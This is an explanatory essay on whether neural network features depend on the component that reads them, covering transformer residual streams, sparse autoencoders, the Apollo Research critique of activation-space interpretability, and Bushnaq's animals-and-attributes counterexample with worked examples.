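# Do the features of a neural network depend on which component reads them?

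## How do many components read the same activation vector?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains neural networks through their internal computation. Most of it now concerns the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each one. Its layers update these vectors one after another. Researchers search the vectors for features, which are variables that the network represents and uses, such as whether a word is a surname or whether the text is in French.

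Many components of a transformer read the same activation vector. Each reads it through its own matrix of learned weights, which passes on some aspects of the vector and discards others. This leaves open whether a feature is a property of the vector itself, the same for every component, or exists only relative to a component that uses it. In the second case, one list of features could never describe the network fully.

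### The residual stream

A transformer layer has two stages. First, several attention heads run in parallel and carry information from one token to another. Then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network with one hidden layer of neurons, works on each token separately. Each stage adds its output to the token's vector instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it.

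At a given token, the stream after L layers is

x_L = x_0 + (attn_1 + mlp_1) + ... + (attn_L + mlp_L)

where x_0 is the token's embedding (the vector that the model looks up for it at the start) and attn_l and mlp_l are the outputs of layer l at that token.

Because the stream is a sum, whatever layer 2 adds is still there in layer 9 unless something has removed it. A head in layer 9 can read it directly, without the layers in between passing it on. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) explains that this is why researchers who draw a transformer as a graph of components usually connect each component to every later one. Elhage and colleagues did find some neurons and heads that appear to remove earlier content by adding its negative.

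The individual coordinates of the stream have no special status. If someone rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the network would behave the same. The 300th number in the vector need not mean anything, so researchers look for meaning in directions.

### What heads and MLPs take from the stream

A component reads from the stream by multiplying the activation vector by a weight matrix, and any component that does this is a reader. Most models first rescale the vector with layer normalisation. For any one input, this rescaling is close to a fixed linear map, so analysts usually treat it as part of the weights.

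An attention head reads the vector x in three ways, to produce a query, a key and a value:

q = W_Q x, k = W_K x, v = W_V x

An MLP reads the activation vector x once, by computing W_in x. Each neuron's input is the dot product of x with that neuron's row of input weights in W_in, and it is large when x points the same way as the row. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes these input weights as pattern detectors. The last component to read the stream is the unembedding W_U, which turns the stream's final state into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

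Queries and keys settle where a head attends. Take a token with stream vector x_q and an earlier token with stream vector x_k. The head's attention score for the pair is the dot product of the first token's query with the second token's key, which multiplies out to

score = x_q^T W_Q^T W_K x_k

The product W_Q^T W_K, where T marks a transpose, is the head's QK circuit. Models also divide the scores by a constant, and a function called softmax then converts them into positive weights that sum to one. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) builds its method on the fact that the score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in x_k when x_q is fixed and linear in x_q when x_k is fixed. A direction on the key side therefore affects the score only in combination with a query. It can pass through W_K intact and still contribute nothing to a particular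 score, because the query at that token is orthogonal to the output of W_K for that direction.

The values determine what the head moves. The head averages the values, weighted by attention, and a fourth matrix, W_O, maps the result back into the stream. If A_ij is the attention weight from token i to token j, the head adds the sum over j of A_ij W_O W_V x_j to the stream at token i. The product W_O W_V is the OV circuit.

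Elhage and colleagues justify treating the QK and OV circuits separately with a thought experiment. They imagine running an attention-only transformer once to record every attention weight, then running it again with those weights frozen. In the second run, the output is a linear function of the tokens, and the QK circuits are not used. So a single head uses the same token's vector in two computations, and the architecture doesn't require them to depend on the same information.

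### Rank and null space

GPT-2 small has a residual stream of 768 dimensions, and each of its attention heads works in 64. A head's query matrix W_Q therefore has 64 rows and 768 columns, and its rank, the number of independent directions it can pass on, is at most 64. Its rows span its read subspace. The directions it maps to zero form its null space, which has at least 704 dimensions. Any change to the stream is the sum of a part in the read subspace and a part in the null space, and only the first part alters the query.

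The same arithmetic holds for W_K and W_V. A head's three matrices together read at most 192 of the stream's 768 dimensions, or a quarter. The QK and OV products are 768-by-768 matrices, but their rank also cannot exceed 64. Elhage and colleagues say a head's size is typically between a hundredth and a tenth of the stream's. In GPT-2 small it is a twelfth, which is fairly wide by that standard.

By contrast, W_in in a GPT-2 small MLP has 3,072 rows, four for each dimension of the stream. The layer as a whole can therefore depend on every direction, although each neuron reads only one.

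For example, suppose the stream has three dimensions. Reader A outputs the first two coordinates, (x1, x2), so its null space is the third axis. Reader B outputs (x1 + x2, x3), so its null space is the line along (1, −1, 0). Moving along that line raises x1 by as much as it lowers x2 and leaves x3 unchanged.

| Vector in the stream | Reader A receives | Reader B receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1, 3) | (2, 1) | (3, 3) |
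| (3, 0, 3) | (3, 0) | (3, 3) |
| (2, 1, 4) | (2, 1) | (3, 4) |
| (3, 1, 3) | (3, 1) | (4, 3) |

In the first row, A and B get different inputs from the same vector. The second row adds a step along B's null space to that vector, which changes A's input but not B's. The third row instead adds a step along A's null space to the first vector, so only B's input changes. In the last row, x1 alone increases by one, and both inputs change.

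Suppose earlier layers wrote three separate features along the three axes. B would receive the first two only as a sum, so two units of the first plus one unit of the second would be indistinguishable from three units of the first. A would receive those two separately but would not receive the third. Someone who studied only A and someone who studied only B would each count two features, but their lists would not match.

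The difference between the two readers is small here, because the list (x1, x2, x3) works for both. A reads two of its entries, and B reads one entry and one sum. Supporting the stronger claim that two readers may use different bases for the same activations requires a more careful example.

### How many readers there are

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and its components read the residual stream vector that enters the seventh layer at a given token 223 times. The 12 heads of that layer read exactly this vector, each as a query, a key and a value, which makes 36 readings. The layer's MLP reads it after the heads have added their outputs, and every later layer reads it with more added. The original vector remains a term in each of those sums, so the later components read it too. The total is 216 readings by heads (6 layers × 12 heads × 3 readings), six by MLPs and one by the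 unembedding.

These readers cannot each have a separate part of the stream. The 12 queries in one layer would just fit, since 12 times 64 is 768, but all 36 readings would need 2,304 dimensions, three times as many as the stream has. Over the second half of the network, the heads' matrices have 13,824 rows and the MLPs have 18,432 neurons. Together they give 42 read directions for each dimension of the stream, not counting the unembedding.

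The count for the whole network is larger. Conmy and colleagues put the number of connections between components in GPT-2 small at about 32,000. Connecting every component to every later head (with query, key and value as separate inputs), every later MLP and the output gives 32,491. The paper's automated search kept only 68 of these connections as the circuit for one task, completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Only a few readings therefore matter for any single behaviour, but a list of features for the whole model has to be valid for all of them.

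*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every component a separate copy at every token, which increases the graph of GPT-2 small from 32,491 connections to an average of nearly 600,000 for one set of prompts. Most of the added connections are copies of the original ones, since 16 copies of the original graph, for a prompt of 16 tokens, make about 520,000 connections. The rest run from one token to later ones through the attention heads. A head computes the key and value of a token once, and every later token can use them.

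### Features, superposition and sparse dictionaries

Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the stream. An activation vector is then approximately a weighted sum of feature directions, and each weight gives the strength of one feature on the current input. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls this view the linear representation hypothesis and treats it as a useful approximation, since researchers have also found representations that do not fit it.

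Superposition is the further hypothesis that a network stores more features than its vectors have dimensions. The feature directions then cannot all be at right angles, so each feature interferes a little with others. This interference does little harm if only a few features are active at a time. The main evidence for superposition is indirect. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, as superposition would predict, but Barez and colleagues point out that other mechanisms can also cause this.

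If both hypotheses hold, it may be possible to recover the features with a sparse dictionary, a large set of directions such that each activation is a weighted sum of a few of them. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool. It uses x to compute a strength for every dictionary element, then rebuilds x as the sum of the elements weighted by those strengths. Training penalizes both the error in the rebuilt vector and the total strength of the elements. Researchers measure sparsity by L0, the average number of elements active per input. For one common type of SAE, which fixes L0 in advance, Barez and colleagues report typical values between 32 and 150, from a dictionary with several times as many elements as the stream has dimensions.

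A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output from that MLP's input (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). An SAE's loss penalizes every error in x in proportion to its squared size, even if the error lies along a direction that has no effect on some or all readers. The only errors a transcoder's loss penalizes are errors in predicting one MLP's output, so its dictionary is specific to that MLP.

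Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from a layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which method had produced each one. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. This difference is too small to favour either method, and whether people can interpret a feature is a separate question from whether the network uses it.

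Barez and colleagues report that SAEs with the same design and training data, but different random starting points, often share fewer than half of their features. A difference between two dictionaries for the same vector therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the components reading it differ.

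## Why define features by what reads them?

A sparse autoencoder's loss does not depend on what later layers do with the activation vector. In January 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that this may be a fundamental weakness. They claimed that decomposing one layer's activations in isolation will probably find features of the activations, when the aim is to find features of the model.

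Features of the activations are those that best explain the statistical structure of the vectors. One possible criterion is to choose the features that describe the activations in the fewest bits. Features of the model are the variables that its own computation uses. To find these, the Apollo researchers suggest choosing the features that give the simplest graph of the whole network, with a node for each feature and an edge wherever one feature helps to compute another. *Concept frustration* (2026) draws a similar contrast, noting that an SAE's features are not conditioned on relevance to the task.

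### How the two kinds of feature can differ

Suppose a model computes some function of two numbers, u and v. In the data, every pair (u, v) lies on one complicated curve, but the model treats the two numbers as independent. The curve is a real pattern in the activations, so a dictionary can capture it, yet no computation in the model depends on it. Large models probably contain many such patterns, because activations are functions of the input and preserve far more of the input's statistical relationships than a finite model can use. Switching to a transcoder may not help. If an MLP only rotates the plane, a transcoder can still divide the curve into short segments and match each one to its rotated copy.

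The model may also use the curve but divide it up differently. The Apollo researchers imagine a curve in a ten-dimensional space that an SAE covers with 500 elements, each active on a tiny segment. The later layers might instead use 100 directions that divide most of the curve more coarsely and a few important stretches much more finely. Most elements of either set would then have no close match in the other. An SAE on the input to GPT-2 small's first layer does learn elements that each cover a segment of the curve encoding token position.

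Intermediate steps of a computation can produce directions that nothing uses. For example, an MLP might approximate the square of a number with ten hidden neurons. Its output weights read only one direction in the ten-dimensional hidden space, the one along which the neurons' activations add up to the square, and ignore the other nine dimensions. An SAE on the hidden activations would probably return several directions and miss the one the output weights read. The gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden activations is always a multiple of the output weights, so it reveals that direction, but a method that uses this gradient is using information about what reads the activations.

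With ten neurons and one output, you can find the direction that gets read by looking at the output weights. The Apollo researchers extend the example to an MLP with 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions, using ten neurons for each. Each neuron serves 20 functions on average, so the ten-dimensional subspaces overlap. An SAE might find directions that make partial sense, since they would cluster around the right subspaces, but it couldn't tell which direction later layers read and which are by-products.

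### "Red square", or "red" and "square"?

The remaining example is about how finely to divide what the model represents. Suppose a layer represents four objects in two dimensions, with colour on the first axis (red is +1, blue is −1) and shape on the second (square is +1, circle is −1). A dictionary could have one element for each object, pointing along the four diagonals, or one each for red, blue, square and circle, pointing along the axes. Both rebuild every activation perfectly. The first represents each object with one element at a strength of √2 (about 1.41), while the second uses two elements with a total strength of 2. SAE training will therefore favour the first, whether it penalises the number of active elements or their total strength.

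What the model uses depends on the neurons that read the layer. The table shows three possible neurons. The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

| Object | Activation (x1, x2) | Red neuron: ReLU(x1) | Square neuron: ReLU(x2) | Red-square neuron: ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red square | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
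| Blue square | (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One network might have only neurons like the first two, so that it uses colour and shape separately. Another might have only neurons for particular combinations. Both could have the same activations in this layer, and an SAE would then learn the same dictionary for both, which would be wrong for at least one of them.

Sparsity sometimes favours separate features over combinations. Suppose there are two groups of nine features, with an average of three active in each group. An SAE with one element per feature would have 18 elements, about six of them active at a time. An SAE with one element for each pair, taking one feature from each group, would have 81, about nine of them active. A well-tuned SAE would therefore learn the 18 separate features, but the model might still use the 81 pairs, because a network doesn't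 have to compute with the sparsest description of its activations.

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, trained a small model to compress four features into two dimensions. The features came in two pairs, and every input contained one feature from each pair. SAEs trained on the compressed vectors mostly learned combinations of features. When three quarters of the inputs instead contained a single feature, more SAEs learned the original four, but not reliably.

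Commenters objected that the SAEs' results were not errors, because the experimenters had chosen the original four features and the compressed vectors contained no information about that choice. The diagonals were the main directions of variation in the data. Anders accepted this objection for the first dataset, where paired features always had equal strength. The objection seems right, and it supports the Apollo researchers' claim that if the activations fit both descriptions, only a component that reads them can make one description correct for the model.

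The activations do limit what a reader can compute. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) discusses a code with a separate neuron for every combination of colour and shape. By taking a weighted sum of these neurons, a later neuron can respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles. This is impossible in the two-dimensional layout above, where no single neuron can respond to red squares and blue circles and ignore the other two objects. Olah also points out that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, would find "red" in the one-neuron-per-combination code, although he thinks that code has no red feature. A successful probe therefore shows that a reader could extract a variable, but not that any reader does.

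### Replies to the argument

Some critics replied that researchers can test whether the model uses a feature by changing its strength while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as expected. Researchers can also search for the same feature in a model with random weights, or in shuffled data, and discard it if it appears there too.

Interventions give evidence that a direction matters, but a reply in the same discussion was that this is not enough. Researchers don't know exactly what the correct output after an intervention would be, and a direction close to the true feature will have nearly the same effect. The two-by-two case has the same problem. Removing the red-square element from a red square moves the activation from (1, 1) to (0, 0). This silences the red and square neurons in one network and the red-square neuron in the other, so the element passes the test in both.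 A better test would change only the shape, from (1, 1) to (1, −1), and record each neuron. The red neuron stays at 1 and the red-square neuron drops to 0. This distinguishes the two networks, but only because it compares how particular readers respond.

The control with random weights has had mixed results. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs produce about equally interpretable features on randomly initialised and trained transformers, though the features from random ones are mostly simple, such as a response to one particular token. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared the features from trained and random models and found little similarity. SAEs on trained models therefore capture something that training produced. But training also changes the statistics of the activations, so this result is consistent with SAE features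 being features of the activations or features of the model.

Other critics doubted that the mismatch matters much. If a dictionary has "red square" and "red circle" but the model uses "red", a researcher can add up the effects of the two elements to recover the effect of red. On this view, an SAE translates the network's computation into human terms, and a translation may divide things up differently from the original. One critic thought it would already be a great achievement to know which concepts a model represents, even without knowing how it organises them.

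The Apollo researchers answered that this defence would work equally well for the raw coordinates of the activation vector. Those coordinates reconstruct the vector exactly, and every feature is a linear combination of them. Nobody considers them an explanation, because the whole task is to work out which combinations the model uses. If that requires information from later layers, decomposing activations in isolation does not complete the task. The researchers also warned that features without a clean causal role could mislead people who only want to monitor a model. They conceded, however, that their examples don't prove that the approach must fail.

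I think the critics are right about usefulness and the Apollo researchers are right about what the method identifies.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) judges SAEs on specific tasks by comparing them with dictionaries built from known concepts. This can show that an SAE is useful without determining which features are the true ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) concludes that an SAE gives a pragmatically useful decomposition, not a complete list of the features the model uses, because SAEs vary so much with their random initialization.

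### Three definitions

The dispute is easier to follow with three definitions, which differ in how much of the network they refer to.

A reader-blind definition refers only to the distribution of the activation vector x. SAE features are reader-blind. Engels, Michaud and colleagues also give a reader-blind definition, in which a multi-dimensional feature is irreducible if it can't be split into lower-dimensional parts that are independent or never occur together. Two networks with the same distribution of x have the same reader-blind features, even if their later layers compute different things.

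A reader-relative definition starts from one reader r and the vectors that it cannot tell apart:

x ~_r x' if and only if r(x) = r(x')

This is an equivalence relation, so it sorts every possible activation vector into exactly one class. A variable is a feature relative to r if it has the same value throughout each class, that is, if r's output alone determines it. In the table above, the red neuron sorts the four objects into two classes by colour, and the square neuron sorts them by shape. The red-square neuron puts the red square in one class and the other three objects in another. Colour is therefore a feature relative to the red neuron but not relative to the red-square neuron, which outputs zero for both a red circle and a blue circle.

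A network-relative definition replaces r with everything downstream. If N(x) is the model's final output when x is the activation at one place and the rest of the input stays fixed, then

x ~_N x' if and only if N(x) = N(x')

If every reader responds identically to two vectors, the network's final output is the same for both. The final output can also be the same when some readers respond differently, since a later component may cancel the difference or be unaffected by it.

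Exact equality of final outputs is a very strict condition for the residual stream. The unembedding of a model like GPT-2 small has far more rows than the stream has dimensions, so it generally has no null space. Any change to the stream therefore reaches the output scores unless later layers cancel it. A looser condition is that the output stays nearly the same. In *Characterizing stable regions*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found regions of the residual stream within which small changes barely affect the output, with sharp changes at the boundaries. The regions emerge during training, become more defined in larger models and seem to follow differences in meaning. In an interim report on GPT-2, Stefan Heimersheim found that a smaller change is enough to affect the output when it is towards another real activation than when it is in a random direction.

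Approximate equality does not give strict classes, though, because x can be close enough to x' and x' close enough to x'' while x and x'' are too far apart. The number of regions then depends on the tolerance the researcher chooses.

### Linear readers and nonlinear readers

A reader that only multiplies by a matrix W gives two vectors the same output exactly when their difference lies in the null space of W. Its equivalence relation therefore determines only the subspace it reads. Replacing W with MW, for any invertible matrix M, can change the outputs but not the null space, so the new reader distinguishes exactly the same vectors.

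In the two-by-two case, one linear reader might output (x1, x2) and another (x1 + x2, x1 − x2). Each output determines the other, so both readers distinguish the same vectors. Neither set of directions is more correct, even though the first reader seems to read colour and shape and the second combinations of them. Singular value decomposition ranks a matrix's directions by how strongly the matrix amplifies them, but M can change that ranking without changing what the reader distinguishes. The exception is a reader with a one-dimensional read subspace, such as the output weights in the squaring example, because a line has only one direction, up to sign.

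A nonlinearity after the matrix removes most of this freedom. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so a linear map after it generally can't undo mixing of the neurons' inputs before it. The only invertible changes that later weights can always undo are reordering the neurons and multiplying each input by a positive number, so each neuron's input direction matters individually.

In the example, suppose one layer has a red neuron and a square neuron, and another has one neuron for each of the four objects. Both layers read the whole plane, so before the ReLU they distinguish the same vectors. Moving the blue square from (−1, 1) to (−2, 1) makes it a stronger blue. The first layer's output stays at (0, 1) because the red neuron is below its threshold at both points. In the second layer, the blue-square neuron computes ReLU(−x1 + x2 − 1), which rises from 1 to 2. The thresholds are lines in the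 plane, along the axes for the first layer and parallel to the diagonals for the second. GPT-2's neurons use a smooth variant of ReLU, so their classes are only approximate.

Thresholds also let a reader pick out more directions than there are dimensions, as superposition requires. For example, three feature directions can lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, each with a neuron that computes the ReLU of its dot product with x. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU removes the interference, giving outputs of 1, 0 and 0. A linear reader would pass on the same plane, but it could not single out these three directions from any others. The method depends on sparsity, because when all three features are active at equal strength, the vectors cancel and every output is zero. Olah points out more generally that retrieving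 items stored in superposition requires a nonlinearity.

These individual directions are still not necessarily the features. Each of the squaring network's ten ReLU neurons picks out its own direction in the hidden space, but the variable the network uses is a weighted sum of all ten.

Softmax, the nonlinearity in attention, works differently because it acts on scores and not on the coordinates of the query. Suppose a head chooses between two earlier tokens with keys k1 and k2. The weight on the first token is

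1 / (1 + e^(−q·(k1 − k2)))

where q is the query, and any scaling constant is left out. The weight depends on the query only along the direction k1 − k2. Two queries that differ at right angles to it produce the same attention, even though a linear reader of the full query would distinguish them. With other keys, a different direction matters, so the features relative to a head's attention depend on which keys the model produces as well as on W_Q. Softmax also suppresses small differences among losing tokens. If the top score is 5, raising another token's score from −5 to −3 lifts its weight from about 0.005% to about 0.03%.

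Once the attention weights are fixed, a head's output is linear in its values. By itself, the head therefore picks out a subspace for the values but no particular directions within it.

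## Can two circuits use different bases for the same activations?

The example of red and blue squares used two networks, one that used colour and shape separately and one that used combinations of them, so a researcher could choose the right dictionary for each network. If a single network contains both kinds of reader, the researcher can no longer choose one right dictionary for the whole network.

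Lucius Bushnaq, one of the Apollo researchers behind *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, argued that two circuits can use different bases for the same activations, and guessed that this is very common. He made the argument in his thread of short notes on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. The exchange probably dates from 2025, since the replies mention a method that his group published in late January of that year.

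### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

Bushnaq separates three assumptions that researchers often make about features:

1. Each feature is one-dimensional, so its value on an input x is a single number c_i(x).
2. Each feature is linearly represented. Projecting the activation onto the feature's direction f_i approximately recovers its value, so c_i(x) ≈ f_i · x.
3. The features add up to the activation, so x = Σ c_i(x) f_i.

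The third assumption does not follow from the other two, though he thinks many people treat it as if it did. The first two concern what a reader can extract from the vector. The third adds that the features leave nothing out and count nothing twice.

The third assumption is still standard. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), for example, assumes that every activation vector is close to a weighted sum of a few directions from one dictionary, with non-negative weights.

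In the counterexample, a language model has features for 1,000 animals, each with its own direction, and few of them are active at once. All 1,000 directions lie in a 50-dimensional subspace of the activations. Fifty attribute directions, such as size, furriness and tail length, span the same subspace. The vector for an elephant can therefore be written either as one active animal feature or as a combination of the 50 attribute directions.

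Some circuits (small groups of components that together do one job) use the animal directions, for instance to look up facts about elephants or parrots. Others use the attribute directions. For example, a circuit might link any furry animal in a room to allergic reactions. A circuit that stores a fact about houses or economic growth might also use the size direction.

Write f_i for the animal directions, g_j for the attribute directions, and x for the part of the activation in this subspace. Either family rebuilds x completely:

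x = Σ c_i f_i (1,000 animals)

x = Σ b_j g_j (50 attributes)

A dictionary containing all 1,050 features, each at the strength its circuits use, would add the two sums and return 2x instead of x. It therefore can't reconstruct any non-zero activation, even though each feature is one-dimensional and linearly represented.

Some circuits are hard to understand if the dictionary contains only animals or only attributes. With animals, a circuit that looks up facts about parrots has one important connection, but a circuit that reads size has a thousand small ones that matter collectively. With attributes, the size circuit has one connection, but a circuit that responds to "space" and "cat" together has fifty connections for "cat" alone.

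### Four animals in three dimensions

We can count the connections in a small version where the subspace has three axes, for size, furriness and tail length (relative to the body). Four animals have the directions (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), each divided by √3 to give it length 1. Any two of these directions have a dot product of −1/3.

One reader is an elephant neuron that computes ReLU(f_E · x), where f_E is the elephant direction. The other outputs size, the first coordinate of x, with no threshold.

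| Animal | Description | Activation | Elephant reader | Size reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiger | large, furry, long tail | (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) | 0 | 0.58 |
| Elephant | large, bare, short tail | (0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | 1 | 0.58 |
| Rabbit | small, furry, short tail | (−0.58, 0.58, −0.58) | 0 | −0.58 |
| Lizard | small, bare, long tail | (−0.58, −0.58, 0.58) | 0 | −0.58 |

A dictionary element has an edge to a reader if the reader's output depends on that element's strength. The edge's weight is the dot product of the element's direction with the reader's direction. The counts below are for inputs with exactly one animal.

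If the dictionary consists of the four animals, the elephant reader has a weight of 1 on the elephant element and −1/3 on each of the others. The three negative edges can be removed, leaving one, because the ReLU returns zero for a tiger, a rabbit or a lizard with or without them. The size reader has weights of 0.58 on two elements and −0.58 on the other two. It has no threshold, so it needs all four edges.

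If the dictionary is the three attributes, the size reader needs one edge, with a weight of 1. The elephant reader needs all three, with weights of 0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. When the input is an elephant, each attribute supplies a third of the reader's output, so removing any edge lowers the output from 1 to 2/3.

Using all seven elements at full strength gives (1.15, −1.15, −1.15) for an elephant, which is twice the correct vector, so the elephant reader outputs 2 instead of 1. Bushnaq points out that halving every strength corrects the sum, but the elephant reader then gets only 1/2 from the elephant element and 1/6 from each attribute. The size reader gets half its input from the size element and half from whichever animal is present.

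| Dictionary | Edges to elephant reader | Edges to size reader | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four animals | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Three attributes | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| All seven at half strength | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Each reader with its own family | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the full example, suppose there is one reader for each of the 1,050 features. The animal dictionary needs 51,000 edges, the attribute dictionary 50,050, and the half-strength combination 101,050. If each reader could use its own family, 1,050 edges would be enough.

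The factor of one half is arbitrary, since the sum is still x if the animals have a share λ of their full strength and the attributes have 1 − λ. When λ is strictly between 0 and 1, each reader has edges to both families, and at 0 or 1 one family drops out. Alternatively, the strengths could stay at full value and the directions could be half as long. The strengths would then equal the values that the circuits use, which Bushnaq says a dictionary cannot achieve, but the edges would be the same as before. The edge count is therefore a safer way to state the problem than the overshoot.

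Two readers are also too few to prove the point. The basis (1, 1, 0), (0, −0.87, −0.87), (0, 1, −1) gives each a single edge, since only the first vector affects the size reader and only the second affects the elephant reader. A basis like this exists whenever the readers' directions are linearly independent.

Once the network also has linear readers for furriness and tail length, an element for the elephant would have to leave all three attribute readers unaffected, and only the zero vector does that. The counterexample therefore needs more read directions than dimensions. GPT-2 small meets this condition, since its read directions far outnumber the dimensions of its residual stream.

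The strengths in the animal sum also differ from raw projections. The elephant's vector x has projections of 1, −1/3, −1/3 and −1/3 onto the four animal directions, and weighting the directions by these numbers gives a sum of 4x/3 instead of x. With 1,000 animals spread evenly over 50 dimensions, the sum would be about 20x. The equation x = Σ c_i f_i holds once a threshold has removed the interference (here, the −1/3 values) from the strengths.

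### Why the problem is easy to miss

These counts cover all inputs together. On a single input, the animal dictionary gives a very simple graph, because an elephant activates one element, which has one edge to each of the two readers. Bushnaq acknowledges that on any one input a circuit usually has edges only to the few animals that are active.

A researcher who draws graphs one prompt at a time would find an "elephant" feature feeding a circuit on one prompt and a "rabbit" feature feeding it on the next. The researcher would have to compare many prompts to discover that the circuit follows one rule about size.

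An SAE would probably learn the animals, because rebuilding an elephant takes either one animal element at a strength of 1 or 50 attribute elements at about 0.14 each, about 7 in total. One commenter suggested that sparsity should let training recover both families, since methods that penalize total strength can find the true features even when there are more features than dimensions. Bushnaq replied that the attributes are not sparse, because every animal has a value for all fifty. They are sparse only relative to the rest of the network, if the model rarely uses this subspace.

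### Are the animals only sums of attributes?

Several commenters thought the example had only one real family, the attributes. They argued that the attributes can vary freely and that an animal is a set of attributes that often occur together, so a good dictionary should contain the attributes. They compared learning animals as features to an SAE learning "red triangle" when the true features are "red" and "triangle".

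Bushnaq did not object to calling the attributes the base units. He argued that some sums of those units still have their own circuits, and that these circuits would be hard to recognise in a graph made of attributes, just as they would be in a graph made of neurons.

Both families count as features under the reader-relative definition. Whether x lies far enough along the elephant direction is a feature relative to the elephant neuron, and size is a feature relative to the size reader. The commenters' objection depends on ranking features by how they are built, regardless of what reads them.

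A more specific objection was that if "elephant" is a sum of attributes that includes being large and hairless, the model seems unable to represent a tiny elephant or a furry one. It also couldn't distinguish an elephant from a rabbit if both had the same attributes. On this view, a model with a true elephant feature needs a separate label that it can combine with any attributes, even "pink" and "no trunk".

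Bushnaq conceded that his model cannot attach arbitrary attributes to an elephant but said it can attach a few. For example, it can add the "tiny" direction to the elephant direction, and later circuits can read either one. The two directions interfere because the elephant direction already has a size component. Each animal has a coefficient of around 1/√50, or 0.14, on each of the fifty attributes, so adding one contrary attribute at full strength lowers the elephant reading from 1 to about 0.86.

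In the three-dimensional version, the interference is 1/√3, or about 0.58, so a furry elephant has an elephant reading of only 0.42. The example therefore needs many dimensions to be realistic.

Each further contrary attribute subtracts another 0.14, and seven of them would cancel the elephant almost completely. Bushnaq therefore puts the limit on the order of √50 attributes at once, or fewer if the network also has to compute with them. He adds that a model with random feature directions has the same limit, so it comes from superposition in general. The model could also give tiny elephants their own point in the space, as if they were a separate species that looked like tiny elephants.

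The reply seems adequate for a model that rarely receives inputs with unusual combinations of features. One critic even described how training might produce such a model. If a circuit needs to detect elephants and every elephant in the training data is grey, the circuit can read "elephant plus grey" and never receive a gradient that separates the two.

### Labels, rabbits and fine-tuning

If each animal had a label direction independent of its attributes, an activation would be a label plus some attributes, and an ordinary dictionary of labels and attributes would describe it at the correct strengths. Bushnaq answered that his animals have no such labels, but that the argument still holds if they have partial ones. He suggested a 100-dimensional subspace in which 50 dimensions hold the attributes and the animals' positions in the other 50 are random. He first said he should double-check this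 version, and later said he still believed it.

Whether this works depends on what the animal circuits read. If the elephant circuit reads only the random half of the elephant direction, the labels-and-attributes dictionary gives it a single edge, which solves the problem. If it reads the whole direction, it still has one edge to the label and fifty to the attributes, as before.

If the two halves have equal weight, reading both reduces the typical interference from another animal from about 0.14 of the signal to 0.10. But reading only the label makes the circuit reliable for pink elephants. A network trained on many unusual elephants would therefore be less likely to have the problem than one trained on ordinary ones.

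Another commenter proposed using both families and choosing the shortest description for each input. An ordinary rabbit would be "rabbit", and a very cute rabbit would be "rabbit" plus a little "cute". In the three-dimensional version, suppose a rabbit's size increases by 0.5. The animal dictionary needs three elements to describe the result ("rabbit" at 1, "tiger" at 0.43 and "elephant" at 0.43), and the attribute dictionary also needs three. The mixed description needs two, "rabbit" at 1 and "size" at 0.5.

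This describes the activation well and adds up correctly. But the size reader's input is −0.08, not 0.5, because the rabbit contributes −0.58. The reader still needs an edge to every animal as well as to the size element. Bushnaq had made the general point earlier in the thread that a dictionary can contain all 1,050 directions, with any rule for choosing the strengths, but the strengths will not equal the variables that the circuits use. A short description of the activation therefore doesn't guarantee a short description of the computation.

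He accepted the odd consequence that adding "cute" to a rabbit makes it cuter than either the rabbit or the word alone would suggest. He compared this to associations in his own mind.

The last objection was about fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data. Suppose fine-tuning teaches the model how many points each animal's name scores in Scrabble, and the model stores this as a new attribute. An old circuit for "elephants are afraid of mice" would still read the old sum of attributes, while new circuits would read a sum that includes the Scrabble score. A tool that called both sums "elephant" would hide this difference. In a model with a separate elephant label, old and new circuits would at least share that label.

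Bushnaq agreed that such a tool would be bad and said it should report two related but distinct features. But he argued that the problem wasn't specific to his example, because fine-tuning can shift the elephant direction in any model, for instance to reduce interference from newly learned features, while the old circuits may keep reading the old direction. On rereading, he recognised that the commenter probably cared that the difference was structured in one case and random in the other, but he did not think this mattered if the tool was precise enough to detect the difference.

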